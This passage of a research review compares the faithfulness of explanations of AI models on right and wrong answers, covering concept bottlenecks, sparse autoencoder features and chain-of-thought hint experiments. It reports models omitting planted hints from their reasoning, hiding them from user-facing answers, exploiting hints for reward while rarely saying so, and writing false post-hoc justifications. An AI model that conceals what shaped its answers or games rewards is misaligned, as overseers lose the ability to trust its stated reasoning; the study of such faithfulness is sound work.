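The method also chooses its phrases by this score. Two older methods, Text-To-Concept and TEXTER, instead choose phrases by their similarity to a picture. In 7 of 10 comparisons, their lead over random phrases was smaller on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. Concept-based explanations can therefore get better or worse on errors, depending on the method, even with the same classifiers and score.

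Yamauchi and colleagues' second measure shows a much larger improvement on errors, with the insertion score for ResNet-18 nearly tripling. This measure moves the feature vector further and converts the predicted class's lead over its closest rival into a number between 0 and 1. A slight change in the lead affects that number about 14 times as much at a lead of 0 as at a lead of 4, and wrong predictions tend to have small leads. The deletion score of random phrases also more than tripled, so most of the improvement probably reflects low confidence.

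A score for the predicted class alone also can't show why that class beat the right one. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether an explanation can reproduce the outputs for all classes. They multiply each concept's value by its importance, add up the results for each class, and compare the resulting probabilities with the classifier's:

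distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences in probability

A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. If the classifier gives "wolf" 0.6 and "husky" 0.4, and the explanation implies 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3, even though both rank "wolf" first.

Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically. On everyday objects, the best had a distance of 0.195 and the worst 0.932. One of them, CRAFT, matched the classifier's top answer 91% of the time but had a distance of 0.878. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many of the methods do badly because they learn each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. This could matter a lot for errors. If a husky were misclassified as a wolf, the explanation would use concepts learned only from pictures of wolves. But the benchmark doesn't separate correct outputs from errors, so it doesn't show whether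 the distance is larger on errors.

### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in. It first predicts concepts, such as stripes and hooves, and then calculates the label from those predictions alone. An analyst can repeat the second step with the true concepts to find out which step caused an error.

| Label from predicted concepts | Label from true concepts | Likely explanation |
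|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Error in predicting the concepts |
| Wrong | Wrong | Error in the label step, or a concept is missing |
| Right | Wrong | Hidden information, or luck |

The last row is a sign of leakage, meaning that the predicted concepts carry information about the label that the true concepts don't. For instance, a concept might take the value 0.91 for one class and 0.93 for another, both of which look like "yes". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".

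Leakage can make the table misleading. Suppose this model misreads the team's name and gives the wrong label. Replacing its value for "young" with the true one also removes the team name hidden in that value, which may correct the label. The analyst would then conclude that the model had misjudged the person's age, although the error came from the team's name. Correcting a concept can also make a right label wrong. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand can lower its accuracy.

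Rounding every concept to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures and retraining the model. The concepts are now meaningless, so with ten classes the model's accuracy should fall to 10%, and any accuracy above that is leakage. However, this check measures average leakage over all pictures, and a model can leak little on average but a lot on the pictures it gets wrong.

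Some models add a path that bypasses the concepts to improve accuracy, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes. An error can then arise entirely outside the concepts, so correcting the concepts would not reveal it.

### Sparse features as explanations of errors

Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in language models. These rewrite a model's internal state at one point as a sum of a few active features. The transcoders in replacement models are similar, but they imitate a block of neurons.

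Several recent studies connect such features with errors. *FailSAE* (2026) compares the features active when vision-language models are right with those active when they are wrong, and uses them to predict failures. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to types of hallucination, such as confusing one entity with another. A feature may predict errors without causing them, for example because it responds to difficult questions or to questions about dates. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines this distinction for multiple-choice questions.

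Features that researchers find by contrasting two groups of texts are especially easy to misread. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active in reasoning text than in other text. Depending on the model and dataset, 45% to 90% of these features also became active when a few words typical of reasoning appeared in text without reasoning. Contrasting wrong answers with right ones could produce "error features" with the same flaw.

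Interventions provide better evidence, but the results are mixed. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing some features that are active just before a hallucination can steer what the model writes. Other features become active only during or after the false text, so they can't have started it. Basu and colleagues increased the activation of 20 features associated with urgent cases in another language model and corrected none of its 79 misses. But they had trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases, and changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

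Even a successful intervention may not change the model's own answer. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), restoring selected features can correct an error in a separate classifier that takes them as input, while the language model's output stays the same.

None of these results measures faithfulness separately for right and wrong answers, and no such comparison seems to exist for sparse features. There is some reason to expect faithfulness to differ between the two. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. When some features were more common than others, the best type recovered 43% of them and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were mostly the most active ones. If a mistake depends on a rare feature, the explanation may leave that feature out.

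*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses the share of variation in the internal state that an autoencoder fails to reproduce as a warning that the autoencoder's features may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. One easy part of the comparison would be to report this share separately for right and wrong answers, as with the unexplained share of an attribution graph.

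## Reasoning written for answers that a planted hint made wrong

A chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of sparse features, but it is just as hard to check, because usually nobody knows what made the model go wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem with their wolf classifier by planting the snow themselves. With language models, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an extra line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model's answer changes from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

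mention rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

A higher rate is better. Most of these studies call the rate "faithfulness", but it only measures whether the reasoning mentions one known cause. Some answers also switch by chance, so if the hint played no part in 10 of 100 switches, even a perfectly faithful model might mention it in only 90.

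### The first experiments

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the prompt began with solved examples whose options Turpin and colleagues had rearranged so that (A) was always correct. In the other, the prompt suggested an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the biased prompts lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the rearranged options.

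In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the tests used six kinds of hint and two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and the harder GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

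Cornish and Rogers add that the models in Chen and colleagues' study mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder, or when the hint seemed to come from an illicit source. Neither they nor Young give figures for the effect of difficulty, or separate rates for right and wrong hints. Models get more of the hard questions wrong, so mention rates could be lower for wrong answers even if being wrong made no difference to the reasoning. The record-matching study has the same problem.

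Older models without reasoning training seem to be less open about what shaped their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested seven kinds of cue and found that reasoning models described the cues that had influenced them much more reliably than models such as GPT-4o.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 MMLU and GPQA questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint, which only moved that option to position (A), rarely changed an answer, so the table leaves it out.

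| Hint | Switches | Mention rate, Claude as judge | Mention rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
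| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two columns score the same responses by different methods, and the professor hint has the second-lowest mention rate by one method and the highest by the other. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method accepted any response with a keyword such as "professor" and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models. A response that notes the professor's opinion but argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore pass the keyword test but not Claude's.

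By Claude's judgement, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Young considers the models' ranking stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth. If the choice of judge can matter this much, a comparison of right and wrong answers needs a judge that is equally strict with both.

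The rate also depends on which text counts as the explanation. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords in about 10,500 responses that had followed a wrong hint:

- 32.4% mentioned the hint in both texts
- 55.4% mentioned it only in the thinking text
- 0.5% mentioned it only in the answer
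- 11.8% mentioned it in neither

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. Someone who read only the answers would find no mention of what caused these errors. However, the keywords used to detect mentions included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in a long text that never refers to the hint. The true share of responses that never mention it may be higher than 11.8%.

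### The missing comparison group

Young's hints all pointed to a wrong option, so every switch to the hinted answer was an error, apart from a few questions where the gold label was probably wrong. The 69.7% is a mention rate for errors, and there is no rate for correct answers to compare it with. Models might mention a hint just as rarely when it leads them to the right answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), the hint points to a random option other than the model's first answer. The hint is therefore sometimes right, but only when the first answer was wrong. One of the datasets, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions, so there the hint is right whenever the first answer was wrong. If a model starts with 70% accuracy on this dataset, 30% of its hints are right. The experiments contain both groups needed to measure a correctness gap, but the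 main results combine them.

| Study | Hint points to | Responses scored | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | a wrong option | switches to the hinted answer | almost none |
| Zaman and Srivastava | any option except the model's first answer | switches to the hinted answer | some, in the same average |
| Cornish and Rogers | always (A), right or wrong | all | nearly all |

Even a separate rate for right hints in Zaman and Srivastava's data would not allow a fair comparison with wrong hints. A right hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, whereas a wrong hint usually causes one on a question it first got right, so the right hints would be tested on harder questions. A fairer test would use questions the model answers correctly about half the time and give each one a right hint in some runs and a wrong hint in others, so that difficulty is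 the same for both. The test would need many runs per question, because the model's answers to such questions often change without any hint.

### DeepSeek-R1 and hints that were right

Cornish and Rogers used both right and wrong hints. Young cites their result as an asymmetry in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The figures are accurate, but they do not compare wrong answers with right ones, so they are not strong evidence that reasoning is more faithful on errors.

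The experiment used 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. The weak and strong hints both pointed to (A), which was correct for 146 puzzles and wrong for 299. The weak hint said the user thought the answer was (A) but wanted the model's opinion. The strong hint was a "dev note" stating that the correct answer was (A). Cornish and Rogers counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint, whether or not the answer changed. They also counted how often it showed signs of rechecking, such as "double-check" or a search for another arrangement.

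| Hint | Points to | Mentioned | Rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 62% |
| Weak | right answer | 6 of 146 (4%) | 54.8% |
| Weak | wrong answer | 89 of 299 (29.8%) | 71.9% |
| Strong | right answer | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 45.2% |
| Strong | wrong answer | 283 of 299 (94.6%) | 99.7% |

Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 solved all but one of the puzzles. The right hints could therefore correct almost no answers, and even the strong wrong hint switched the model from a correct answer to (A) only 31 times. Most of the 283 mentions come from puzzles that the model still got right.

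Cornish and Rogers' counts allow a better comparison, between right and wrong answers given after the same strong, wrong hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 30 of the 31 cases where the model gave in to it (97%), and in about 251 of the 263 where the model kept its original answer (95%). The correctness gap is between −1 and −2 percentage points, which is practically zero. This estimate is very uncertain, because one more wrong answer whose reasoning didn't mention the hint would have lowered the rate for wrong answers from 97% to 94%.

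The big difference between right and wrong hints probably has more to do with whether the hint conflicts with the model's own answer than with whether the hint is correct. DeepSeek-R1 usually worked out the answer from the clues first, so it had a contradiction to address only when the hint pointed to a different answer. In one example, it correctly arrived at (B), observed that the developer note contradicted this, speculated that the puzzle might mean something else, and answered (A). Although this is a bad way to solve a puzzle, it explains the error well because readers can see what went wrong.

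If models mention a hint because it conflicts with their own answer, they should mention hints less often on hard questions, where they have no firm answer for the hint to contradict. That would fit the effect of difficulty in Chen and colleagues' study. The logic puzzles were too easy to test this explanation.

Cornish and Rogers consider the reasoning unfaithful when it omits a correct hint, because the strong hint reduced rechecking from 62% to 45% and the reasoning almost never included the reason. This suggests that a chain of thought can leave out an influence even when the answer is correct. But the hint affected how much the model wrote about checking, not which answer it gave, so leaving it out is less serious than leaving out the cause of an error. They also acknowledge that the hint may have changed only the wording, not the underlying computation.

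When DeepSeek-R1 switched to a wrong hinted answer, it mentioned the hint 75% of the time in Young's study and 97% in Cornish and Rogers', compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. The studies used different hints, questions and judges, and perhaps different versions of the model. Their results also conflict on illicit hints, which models mentioned less often than other hints in Chen and colleagues' study and more often in Young's. As with attribution graphs, comparing right and wrong answers therefore requires rates from the same study.

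### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list every factor in a model's computation. In their experiments with three small models, when the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then looked for signs that these chains of thought still affected the answers.

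One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in up to 60% of the silent cases, depending on the model and hint, and in up to 72% with two larger models. Another test separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Here, *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, "old reasoning" is the text the model wrote without the hint, and "new reasoning" is the text it wrote with the hint.

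direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose *p* is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.60 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so most of the hint's effect comes through the new reasoning. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

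These results show that the reasoning affects the answer, but not that it is accurate. If a model reads a hint and then writes a bogus argument for C, the argument will make C more likely and have a large indirect effect. Deleting it may also change the answer. The argument would therefore do well on both tests, even though it leaves out why the model began arguing for C.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. For the professor hint and the model Gemma-3-4B, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take the increase as a sign that the model often uses the hint without having room to say so. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also mention it at least once in 16 responses 89% of the time. They reply that, if mentions were random, the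 chance should rise for every kind of hint, whereas it stayed almost flat for the less obvious ones. Those hints could just be mentioned extremely rarely, since a rate of 0.1% per response gives only a 1.6% chance over 16 responses. Users also normally read only one response.

Their language-model judge was poor at recognizing mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. The results of the deletion test still held for responses that contained none of the hint's words.

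In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that tests based on mentions can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They require a chain of thought to describe all the causally important internal steps, but not the others. A hint that changed the answer is clearly important, so leaving it out is unfaithful by this definition. This seems right for explaining an error, because a reader who wants to know why the model answered C instead of B needs to know about the hint more than anything else.

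In an example from Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that would produce it. The written steps led to the answer but gave the wrong impression of where the 0.8 came from.

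Barez and colleagues list "soundness", meaning that the reasoning follows proper standards such as logic, among four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. They say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, no account of a reasoning error could be faithful, because an accurate account of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning.

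The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers treat chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning, for example to diagnose errors. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on chain of thought in this way.

### Predicting the model on altered inputs

Mayne and colleagues' "positive case" tests simulatability by having other models predict the explained model's answers to similar inputs. It doesn't use planted hints, which newer models increasingly ignore. The 7,000 pairs of inputs come from seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting heart disease or income, or choosing the better outcome of an unavoidable car crash. The two inputs in a pair usually differ in one or two features.

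Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The normalized gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across models, and averaged 0.43 on a diabetes dataset but only 0.06 on the car crash dataset. A model's own explanations beat those of other models by only 0.02 to 0.04, so another model could have written most of what made them useful. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations written for users helped more than the full chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

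The failures include omissions like those in the hint experiments. In one case from Mayne and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned over $50,000 and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed the prediction when they changed her from white and never married to Black and divorced. Its explanation had not mentioned race or marital status, so someone who relied on it would have expected the prediction to stay the same.

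Mayne and colleagues did not split the gain by whether the model's original answer was correct. They did split it by how confident the model said it was:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy of the model's answers | Gain in prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 11.9 points |
| Medium | 58.1% | 10.2 points |
| Low | 67.8% | 4.5 points |

Higher is better in both columns of results. Explanations helped most where answers were least accurate, the opposite of what we would expect if explanations got worse on errors. But this is weak evidence, because the table pools 18 very different models and only 2% of the predictions concern low-confidence answers. Each row also mixes right and wrong answers, so the gain could still be larger for right answers than for wrong ones within every row.

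The data needed to properly split the results into right and wrong answers already exist. Six of the datasets have gold labels, and the models' average accuracy on them was between 39% and 67%, so even the best models made many errors. But many of these errors may be bad luck. A patient with all the usual signs of heart disease can turn out to be healthy, which makes the model's answer wrong even though its reasoning was sensible. Such an error gives little reason to expect a worse explanation. A split on these datasets could therefore show a smaller gap than one on logic puzzles, where a wrong answer means the reasoning went wrong somewhere.

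## Reasoning behind mistakes the model makes unprompted

Researchers can plant a hint and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it as a cause of the answer. Most mistakes have no planted cause, so studies of ordinary mistakes need another way to check the reasoning. Recent studies have examined the logic of the written steps, asked expert readers to judge the reasoning, or measured the effect of corrupting a step. Their results differ on whether reasoning is less faithful when the model is wrong.

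### Dependence that the logic doesn't account for

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare the earlier steps that influence a model's next step with those the next step logically needs. They count any influence from steps it doesn't need as unfaithful, because someone following the written logic wouldn't expect it.

Suppose a question asks what the pens cost when someone buys 3 packs of 4 pens at £2 a pen, along with a £5 notebook. The model writes:

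1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens.
2. The notebook costs £5, but the question is only about the pens.
3. The pens cost 12 × £2 = £24.

Step 3 depends on step 1 but not step 2. To score step 3, Liu and colleagues give the model the question along with different earlier steps, and calculate the probabilities it assigns to the words in step 3.

| Earlier steps in view | Probability of "24" |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 |
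| 1 only | 0.80 |
| none | 0.30 |

*D*₁ is the distance between the first two rows and measures the effect of the unneeded step. *D*₂ is the distance between the last two rows and measures the effect of the needed step.

unfaithfulness = *D*₁ ÷ (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

Lower is better. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If we treat every number other than 24 as a single alternative:

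*D*₁ = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.04

*D*₂ = 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.53

Step 3 is therefore about 6% unfaithful. If hiding step 2 had lowered the probability to 0.50 instead of 0.80, the score would have been 81% for the same text.

Liu and colleagues calculate this score for the final answer alone and for the whole chain, where they add up *D*₁ and *D*₂ across all the steps and the answer. The whole-chain score also counts harmless influences as unfaithful. Step 2 needs no earlier step, so the score includes any effect step 1 has on its wording, even if step 1 only sets the style. For Qwen3-30B, average scores were 3% to 5% for the final answer and 18% to 26% for the whole chain.

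Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labeled which earlier steps each step depended on. Labels from two alternative models mostly matched its labels, with an F1 of about 0.92 (1 is full agreement).

As a check, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the answer it had already reached, attributed it to an expert and told the model not to mention it. The answer step's unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on the MATH benchmark and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2. In one problem about the area of a circle, it rose from almost zero to 12.5%, although the written derivation remained valid.

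### Wrong answers against right ones

Liu and colleagues compared wrong and right answers using Cliff's delta. Imagine pairing every wrong answer with every right one:

Cliff's delta = share of pairs where the wrong answer has the higher score − share where the right answer has the higher score

The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means the reasoning behind wrong answers was less faithful. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B. The third benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

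| Benchmark | Answer step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.124 | 0.188 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.121 | 0.147 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.253 | −0.181 |

Even at the largest difference, 0.253, the wrong answer had the higher score in only about 63% of pairs. The two columns have opposite signs on every benchmark. For three other models, the answer-step values ranged from −0.025 to 0.202. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither score has a consistently clear link to correctness.

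This is a fair summary of the results as a whole, but the whole-chain scores on mathematics were worse for wrong answers in all six combinations of model and benchmark, with deltas from 0.140 to 0.216. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they were better for wrong answers with three of the four models. The pattern in mathematics may come from difficulty. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, where more earlier steps can influence the next step without being needed for it. The pattern was weaker when Qwen3-30B could lay out its solutions freely, with a delta of 0.078 on MATH.

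The measure is harder to apply to wrong answers. No earlier step justifies a mistake such as 17 × 6 = 92, so DeepSeek had to guess which steps the model had used. Bad guesses would distort the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Few correct answers should have been counted as errors, though, because Liu and colleagues checked by hand the answers that automatic grading had marked wrong.

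The two parts of the answer-step score are more informative than the ratio. For Qwen3-30B, *D*₂ was higher for wrong answers on all three benchmarks, by 0.525, 0.254 and 0.417. So the steps that logically supported an answer influenced it more when it was wrong. One plausible reason is that a model can often guess the answer to an easy question without any steps, so hiding them changes little. For the other models, the difference in *D*₂ ranged from almost nothing to 0.332.

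Fine-tuning provides further evidence that accuracy and this kind of faithfulness do not always improve together. Liu and colleagues trained models on solutions the models had generated, keeping only those with correct answers. On MATH, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, but its whole-chain unfaithfulness also rose, from 17.3% to 19.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the smaller Ministral-3-3B's unfaithfulness fell from 27.4% to 22.0%, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.3%.

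### Uncertainty as a common cause

Answer-step unfaithfulness had a much more consistent link to uncertainty. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The Spearman correlation between entropy and answer-step unfaithfulness was positive for every model and benchmark, ranging from 0.330 to 0.796. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

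This link may be partly arithmetic, because if the needed steps already bring the answer's probability close to 1, the other steps can raise it very little, so *D*₁ will usually be tiny. The link also held only near the end of the reasoning. For steps further from the answer, it weakened and in some cases reversed.

Uncertainty could still explain why other studies find worse explanations for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess when uncertain because training and evaluation reward guessing. Guesses are often wrong. If uncertain answers also have worse explanations, wrong answers will have worse explanations on average, even if being wrong doesn't itself affect the explanation. This effect is similar to that of mixing easy and hard datasets in the record-matching study, and it could have produced some of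 Claude's gap there.

Given this, Liu and colleagues' results for mathematics are odd. Qwen3-30B's answer step was much less faithful when the model was uncertain, but slightly more faithful when it was wrong. If its wrong answers were also more uncertain, as we would expect, they were probably more faithful than equally uncertain right answers. Alternatively, the model may have been about as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar entropy would distinguish between these explanations.

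### Causes outside the written steps

Liu and colleagues' measure covers only the influence of earlier written steps. If a misleading phrase in the prompt or a false belief acquired in training causes a model to get a question wrong, that influence is present whichever steps are included, so it doesn't count towards *D*₁ or *D*₂. A chain of thought could get a perfect score while leaving out the main cause of the mistake.

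In the check with the expert's answer, the score rose when the prompt contained a secret influence. The measure probably detected that the reasoning had become less necessary, not that the model was hiding something. If the expert's answer stayed in the prompt during scoring, as the definition implies, it would have raised the answer's probability in every row of the table. The written steps would then have mattered less, which shrinks *D*₂ and can raise the ratio even if *D*₁ stays the same.

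### What expert readers label as unfaithful

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, found a much larger difference between right and wrong answers. They collected reasoning from four models on algebra, logic, biology and questions about common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The labels divide as follows:

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
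|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 605 | 185 | 76.6% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 48.1% |

A higher share is better, so the correctness gap is 28.5 percentage points. Shen and colleagues call the correlation between correctness and faithfulness weak, at only 0.286. They are right that neither can replace the other, since almost half of the wrong answers had faithful reasoning. But the reasoning behind wrong answers was more than twice as likely to be unfaithful as the reasoning behind correct ones. Cliff's delta for these labels would be 0.285, which is larger than any of Liu and colleagues' values for unfaithfulness.

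Differences between subjects can't explain the gap between right and wrong answers. Shen and colleagues suggest that models are often transparent about mistakes in logic and mathematics but make up explanations when they lack knowledge. Their counts show only a small difference. The experts labelled 49% of the wrong answers in logic and algebra as unfaithful, and 54% of those in the other two subjects. If right answers had been as unfaithful as wrong ones within each group of subjects, about half of them would have been unfaithful, but only 23% were.

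Difficulty could explain part of the gap. On the logic questions, 18% of chains of thought were unfaithful for easy problems, compared with 38% for hard ones. The two small open models also produced 141 of the 204 wrong answers with unfaithful reasoning.

A more basic problem is that the experts could not observe what happened inside the models, so they judged faithfulness from signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, irrelevant justifications and one-sided arguments. These are also signs of bad reasoning, which leads to wrong answers. The instructions said that reasoning with errors can be faithful, but these signs still count against a text that accurately shows the model jumping to a conclusion. The experts' close agreement with each other shows only that they applied the criteria consistently.

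Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than the quality of the writing. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built attribution graphs for a few important tokens in each sentence and compared the structure of the model's computation with that of the written reasoning. The size of the mismatch predicted the experts' labels better than earlier detection methods. However, hard questions might produce both a larger mismatch and more gaps in the text, so this result does not show that the labels are accurate.

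### When the written steps determine the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models follow their written reasoning at all. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they counted the error as having carried through.

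| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B's accuracy | Errors that carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam-style questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, Gemma usually ignored the corrupted step, so the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. On harder tasks, it often followed the corrupted reasoning and gave a wrong answer. Overall, the kind of corruption mattered much less than the task. Changing a number or an arithmetic operation caused a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in school mathematics but 64.5% of the time in a harder arithmetic task.

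The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because automatic scoring sometimes misread correct answers. When people checked a random sample, the rates were 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, so the order stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was much less affected by corrupted steps, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty.

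Models make most of their mistakes on hard questions. If written steps also influence answers more on those questions, the written reasoning may be a better guide to why a model made a mistake than to why it got an easy question right. Liu and colleagues' *D*₂ results for Qwen3-30B also suggest this. But Jia and Mu started only from correct answers and inserted the errors themselves, so they did not measure faithfulness on the models' own mistakes. They also stress that they tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

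| Study | Reasoning counts as faithful if | Right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | the model depends only on the steps it logically needs | no consistent difference |
| Shen and colleagues | experts find no signs of rationalization or broken logic | more faithful on right answers |
| Jia and Mu | corrupting a step changes the answer | not compared |

The first two studies show that reasoning can be unfaithful when the answer is correct and faithful when it is wrong. The last two seem to conflict on hard questions, where experts found more unfaithful reasoning in one study but corrupted reasoning steps had more effect in the other. Both findings can be true, because a model can write an argument full of gaps and still base its answer on it.

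### Explanations written after the answer

Reasoning that comes after an answer can't have caused it. An early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), shows how badly such explanations can go wrong. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time. More than 95% of the time, both models began with "yes" or "no" and then justified the answer.

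In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said no. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had used to defend wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this "snowballing", because the first mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

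The rejection rates should be read with some caution, since a model that answered no to every such question would reject 100% of its false claims. A fair test also needs true claims for comparison.

The study shows that explanations of wrong answers can be unfaithful, but it doesn't show that explanations of right answers are more faithful. Zhang and colleagues argue that these models can't test whether a large number is prime before writing the first word. If GPT-4 had correctly answered "yes, because it has no divisors except 1 and itself", it would not have checked the divisors either. That explanation would have been equally unfaithful, but fact-checking could not have revealed this because the claim is true.

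Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced the number of wrong answers. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that the model could separately recognize as false in about 95% of cases.

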